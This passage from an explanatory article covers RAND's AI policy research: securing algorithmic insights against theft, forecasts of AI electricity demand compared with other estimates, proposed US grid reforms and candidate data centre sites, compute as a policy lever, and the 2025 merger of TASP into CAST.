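In July 2026 a RAND report extended the method to algorithmic insights, the techniques and design knowledge that make AI systems better or cheaper. Alstott is not one of the report's six authors, though Nevo and Bradley worked on both reports. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues drew on a workshop and follow-up discussions with 20 experts. They identified 44 attack vectors in the same nine categories and defined five insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5, against the same five grades of attacker.

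Algorithmic insights can be extremely valuable. Between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the compute needed for a given level of performance about every eight months, which is equivalent to nearly tripling a developer's compute each year. Stolen weights provide a working model immediately, while a stolen technique is useful only to someone with the resources to apply it. But the technique can improve every model they build afterwards.

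Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend dividing knowledge into compartments so that few people know all of it, because limits on outgoing data do little to stop someone from passing on an important idea in a short conversation. At ISL2, teams share sensitive research only with colleagues who need it. ISL3 adds formal compartments and lists of who may access them, and ISL4 adds encryption between them and strict rules on foreign travel. At ISL5, researchers cannot work remotely on the protected insights, nobody can belong to more than one of the most sensitive compartments, and some staff might have to live on site.

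Such restrictions could slow the research they protect, since AI researchers often need to combine ideas from several areas. The experts mostly agreed that strong protection would be costly, but disagreed about whether it was worth it. Most of those from the intelligence world considered physical measures such as soundproofing and shielded rooms essential for defending against states, while some from conventional cybersecurity doubted that they were necessary or worth the money.

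## Energy, compute and the handover to a new centre

Electricity was one of Alstott's public subjects in 2025. In October he appeared on ChinaTalk, Schneider's podcast and newsletter, which published the written version as *RAND's Jeff Alstott on Facts and Policymaking* (2025), subtitled "AI, Energy, and How to Matter in DC". Six months earlier, SCAI had described TASP's work as "policy R&D on technology competition and risks".

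In its February 2025 newsletter, *How Much Power Will AI Systems Need?*, RAND warned that American companies short of power might have to build data centres abroad. That could reduce the United States' lead in AI and make theft easier. The armed guards and government help that the weights report recommended would also be harder to arrange there.

The detailed arguments are in four RAND papers from 2025. Alstott is not an author of any of them, so their forecasts and proposals should not be read as Alstott's own.

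### How much power AI might need

*AI's Power Requirements Under Exponential Growth* estimated that AI data centres worldwide could need 10 gigawatts (GW) of extra power capacity in 2025, more than Utah's entire capacity. The total could reach 68 GW by 2027 and 327 GW by 2030. One gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. A footnote in *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025*, published by the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, credits the forecast to Konstantin Pilz, Yusuf Mahmood and Lennart Heim.

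They projected the growth in the supply of AI chips and worked out how much power the chips would need. If each chip, with its share of the cooling and other equipment, draws 1.4 kilowatts, a million chips need 1.4 gigawatts. Two million need twice as much unless chips become more efficient.

The published totals imply growth of about 69 per cent a year from 2027 to 2030, since 68 × 1.69^3 is about 328. At the same rate, the total would have been about 14 GW in 2024 and 24 GW in 2025, an increase of about 10 GW, which matches the estimate for 2025.

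Small changes in the growth rate make a large difference by 2030. If growth slowed to 40 per cent a year after 2027, the 2030 total would be 187 GW. The forecast estimates how much power chips would need if the trend continued, but a power shortage could end the trend, because companies have little reason to buy chips they cannot power.

The researchers also projected the compute used to train individual models. If that trend holds, training could require 1 GW at a single site by 2028 and 8 GW by 2030, according to TweakTown's *Future AI data center capacity could require 10 gigawatts by 2025*. Supplying 8 GW to one site is harder than supplying it across a country because one local grid has to deliver all of it.

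In August 2025, the research group Epoch AI and the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) published a much lower forecast than RAND's, of just over 100 GW worldwide for all AI in 2030. The United States would account for more than 50 GW of this, up from about 5 GW in 2025, according to S&P Global. Epoch AI's *Power demands of frontier AI training* puts the largest training runs of 2030 at 4 to 16 GW, a range that includes RAND's 8 GW.

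The two forecasts differ more in their starting points than in their growth rates. Going from 5 to 50 GW in five years requires growth of about 58 per cent a year, not far below RAND's 69 per cent. If the United States had half of the world's AI capacity in 2025, as it roughly does in the 2030 forecast, the world total was about 10 GW, compared with the 24 GW implied by RAND's trend. Part of the gap may arise because RAND estimated capacity while S&P Global reported demand. Still, a good count of the data centres already running would help settle the disagreement more than further debate about 2030.

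Forecasts for the United States alone also vary widely. The National Center for Energy Analytics' *The Rise of AI* estimates that AI will require 75 to 100 GW of new generation by 2030, apparently in the United States. According to Rhodium Group's *The Impacts of Rising Electricity Demand from Data Centers on US Energy* (2026), the gap between the lowest and highest forecasts for US data centres in 2030 is larger than the current electricity demand of California and Florida combined.

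Some of these forecasters add up requests to connect to the grid, which makes the total too high, partly because developers may apply in several places for one project. Others count hardware shipments, which is closer to RAND's approach. Rhodium Group also found that newer forecasts tend to be higher. EPRI, for example, recently raised its 2030 estimate for data centres by 55 to 65 per cent from its 2024 figures. RAND's forecast is still high, but it looks less extreme than it did in early 2025.

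### Finding the power in the United States

RAND first called in general terms for simpler permits for power plants, transmission lines and data centres, and for chips that use less energy. In *Possible Options for Unlocking and Securing U.S. Energy for AI Production* (March 2025), Mahmood, Byrd and colleagues set out the steps they considered most urgent for the federal government. They were responding to a public request for ideas for a national AI action plan. NSF had issued the request on behalf of OSTP, Alstott's former office.

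Ismael Arciniegas Rueda, a senior economist whom RAND's *Our Experts* lists as CAST's AI energy lead, was the first author of the next two papers. In *Accelerating Large-Scale Grid Infrastructure Projects to Win the AI Race*, Arciniegas Rueda, Bain and colleagues (2025) compiled 66 barriers to supplying much more electricity. They also suggested that federal investment could raise the potential of two sites for AI data centres from medium to high: the Portsmouth Gaseous Diffusion Plant in the Ohio River Basin and the Wansley Power Plant in the Southeast.

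Arciniegas Rueda and six other researchers then estimated how much capacity the United States could gain by removing such barriers. Their report, *Expanding U.S. Net Available Power Capacity by 2030*, was public by November 2025. According to a later RAND summary, *What Is Blocking U.S. Power Expansion for AI* (2026), the team narrowed the 66 barriers to the 17 that the country could probably address by 2030 and that the federal government could do something meaningful about. They sorted these into four groups and estimated the gain from tackling each.

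| Problem | Examples of remedies | Possible gain by 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Slow permits | Use federal land for priority energy sites and streamline environmental reviews | 16–54 GW |
| Slow, expensive grid connections | Let new generators share existing connections or take over old ones | 65–130 GW |
| Underused transmission lines | Reward grid operators for technology that gets more out of existing lines | 0 to about 7 GW |
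| Too little supplementary power | Support cleaner backup generators and encourage large users to switch to their own power in emergencies | 11–106 GW |

The grid connections offer the largest gain because much of the equipment already exists. A new power plant normally has to wait for slow, expensive studies of its effect on the grid. But a wind farm uses its full connection only when the wind is strong, so a battery at the same site could use the spare capacity without going through the full process. Grid operators can also adjust a transmission line's limit to the weather, since a line can safely carry more power when cool air or wind keeps it from overheating.

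The supplementary power has the widest range because it depends on how many companies take part. Many data centres have backup generators. If they switch to these when the grid is under strain, the grid can serve more customers the rest of the time without new power stations.

RAND estimates that the reforms could make 92 to 297 GW available by 2030. These totals are the sums of the low and high figures for the four groups, so reaching 297 GW would require every group to reach its high figure. Adding the figures is also hard to reconcile with RAND's warning that the reforms depend on each other. For example, faster permits achieve little if a finished plant then has to wait years for a connection. RAND says to treat the numbers as ranges, not precise forecasts.

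In a newsletter, RAND described this as enough power for the coming wave of AI demand. Whether it is enough depends on the demand forecast. Even the low estimate of 92 GW would cover the roughly 50 GW that Epoch AI and EPRI expected AI to need in the United States. But if half of the 327 GW that RAND forecast were in the country, AI would need about 160 GW there, far more than the low estimate. Factories, homes and other data centres would also compete for the new power.

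RAND's *Evaluating Potential Artificial Intelligence Energy Capacity at Different Data Center Sites* (2026) assessed individual sites rather than national totals. It covered 17 Department of Energy sites, two private data centres and three retired plants, and considered energy supply, the local energy system, supporting infrastructure, the environment, and governance and community concerns.

Most sites had moderate potential. The best were the Stargate data centre and the Pantex plant, both in Texas, and the Kansas City National Security Campus in Missouri. Pantex and the Kansas City campus are part of the US nuclear weapons programme and already have tight security, which could make them useful for the highly secure data centres proposed by members of the weights team, although the five categories did not include security.

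### Compute as a policy instrument

Counting chips is useful for regulation as well as for forecasting power demand. Only a few companies make the most advanced chips, and using them in large numbers takes big buildings and a lot of electricity. Governments can therefore track compute more easily than ideas or software. Alstott relied on this in his 2023 Senate testimony when he called for owners of large computing clusters to report them. RAND says the centre's current compute research measures how much compute frontier AI needs and looks for ways to use compute in AI policy.

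When the Chinese company DeepSeek attracted attention in early 2025, Pilz and Heim wrote about how its success changed competition in AI. RAND's summary of their answer was that anyone can download DeepSeek's models. This limits what controls on compute can achieve, because restricting the chips needed to train a model does much less to restrain people who only want to run one that is already public.

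The centre also studied how compute could help countries trust one another. If two countries agreed to limit AI training, each would want to know whether the other was secretly running a larger cluster. The chip security features that Baker and colleagues discussed are one way to find out.

According to RAND, Burdette, Mueller and colleagues did related research there on six ways AI might lead to war, including a country attacking a rival before AI makes the rival too strong. They concluded that AI was unlikely to trigger a major war directly, because leaders usually try to contain crises and nuclear weapons deter attacks. This weakens one argument for treating competition in AI as an emergency, but an agreement that each side can verify would still reduce the fear that might lead a country to attack first.

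### From TASP to CAST

TASP and the Meselson Center merged to form CAST on 1 October 2025, according to RAND. Two days later, ChinaTalk's *RAND's Jeff Alstott on How Facts Can Shape Tech Policymaking* (2025) introduced Alstott as TASP's founding director. This is weak evidence that he still had a management job that week, because the interview may have taken place before the merger and the title "founding director" remains accurate after a centre closes.

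It is still the latest documented description of Alstott's position, and there appears to be no public record of a post after 2025. RAND lists eight people in CAST's leadership, headed by Nevo as founding director, but Alstott is not one of them. Alstott may still have stayed at RAND. In April 2025, SCAI also described Alstott as a senior information scientist and professor of policy analysis there, and either role could have continued without a place in CAST's leadership.

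CAST has eight research areas, according to RAND. Energy, compute, and technology policy and governance continue TASP's work. AI security continues the Meselson Center's work on model weights. Three areas deal with biology: the combination of AI and biotechnology, society's resilience to biological disasters, and mirror life, a potential form of life built from mirror images of ordinary biological molecules. In the eighth, CAST is developing AI analysts to do its own research faster and on a larger scale.

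Biology is therefore much more prominent than it was at TASP, although TASP's remit included biotechnology. In one project that RAND presented at the time of the merger, researchers from RAND and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience considered more than 1,100 publicly available AI tools for biology and examined 57 of the most advanced in detail. They rated 13 as high priorities for reducing risk. Many of the riskiest were fully open source, so an attacker could obtain them as easily as a legitimate scientist could.

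Nevo described CAST's concerns in a July 2026 RAND interview, *Safeguarding the Future in the AI Era*. He considered cyberattacks the most imminent danger and thought AI models that can break into an entire business network without a skilled human might become widely available within a year. He also discussed Canary, a joint project with the AI evaluation group METR, whose tests indicated that models were getting closer to being able to make pathogens on their own.

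In the interview, Nevo discussed data centres as targets for foreign states. He said CAST had given the US government and frontier AI companies recommendations for building data centres that could withstand even the most capable attackers. The interview did not cover energy, though it remains one of CAST's research areas.
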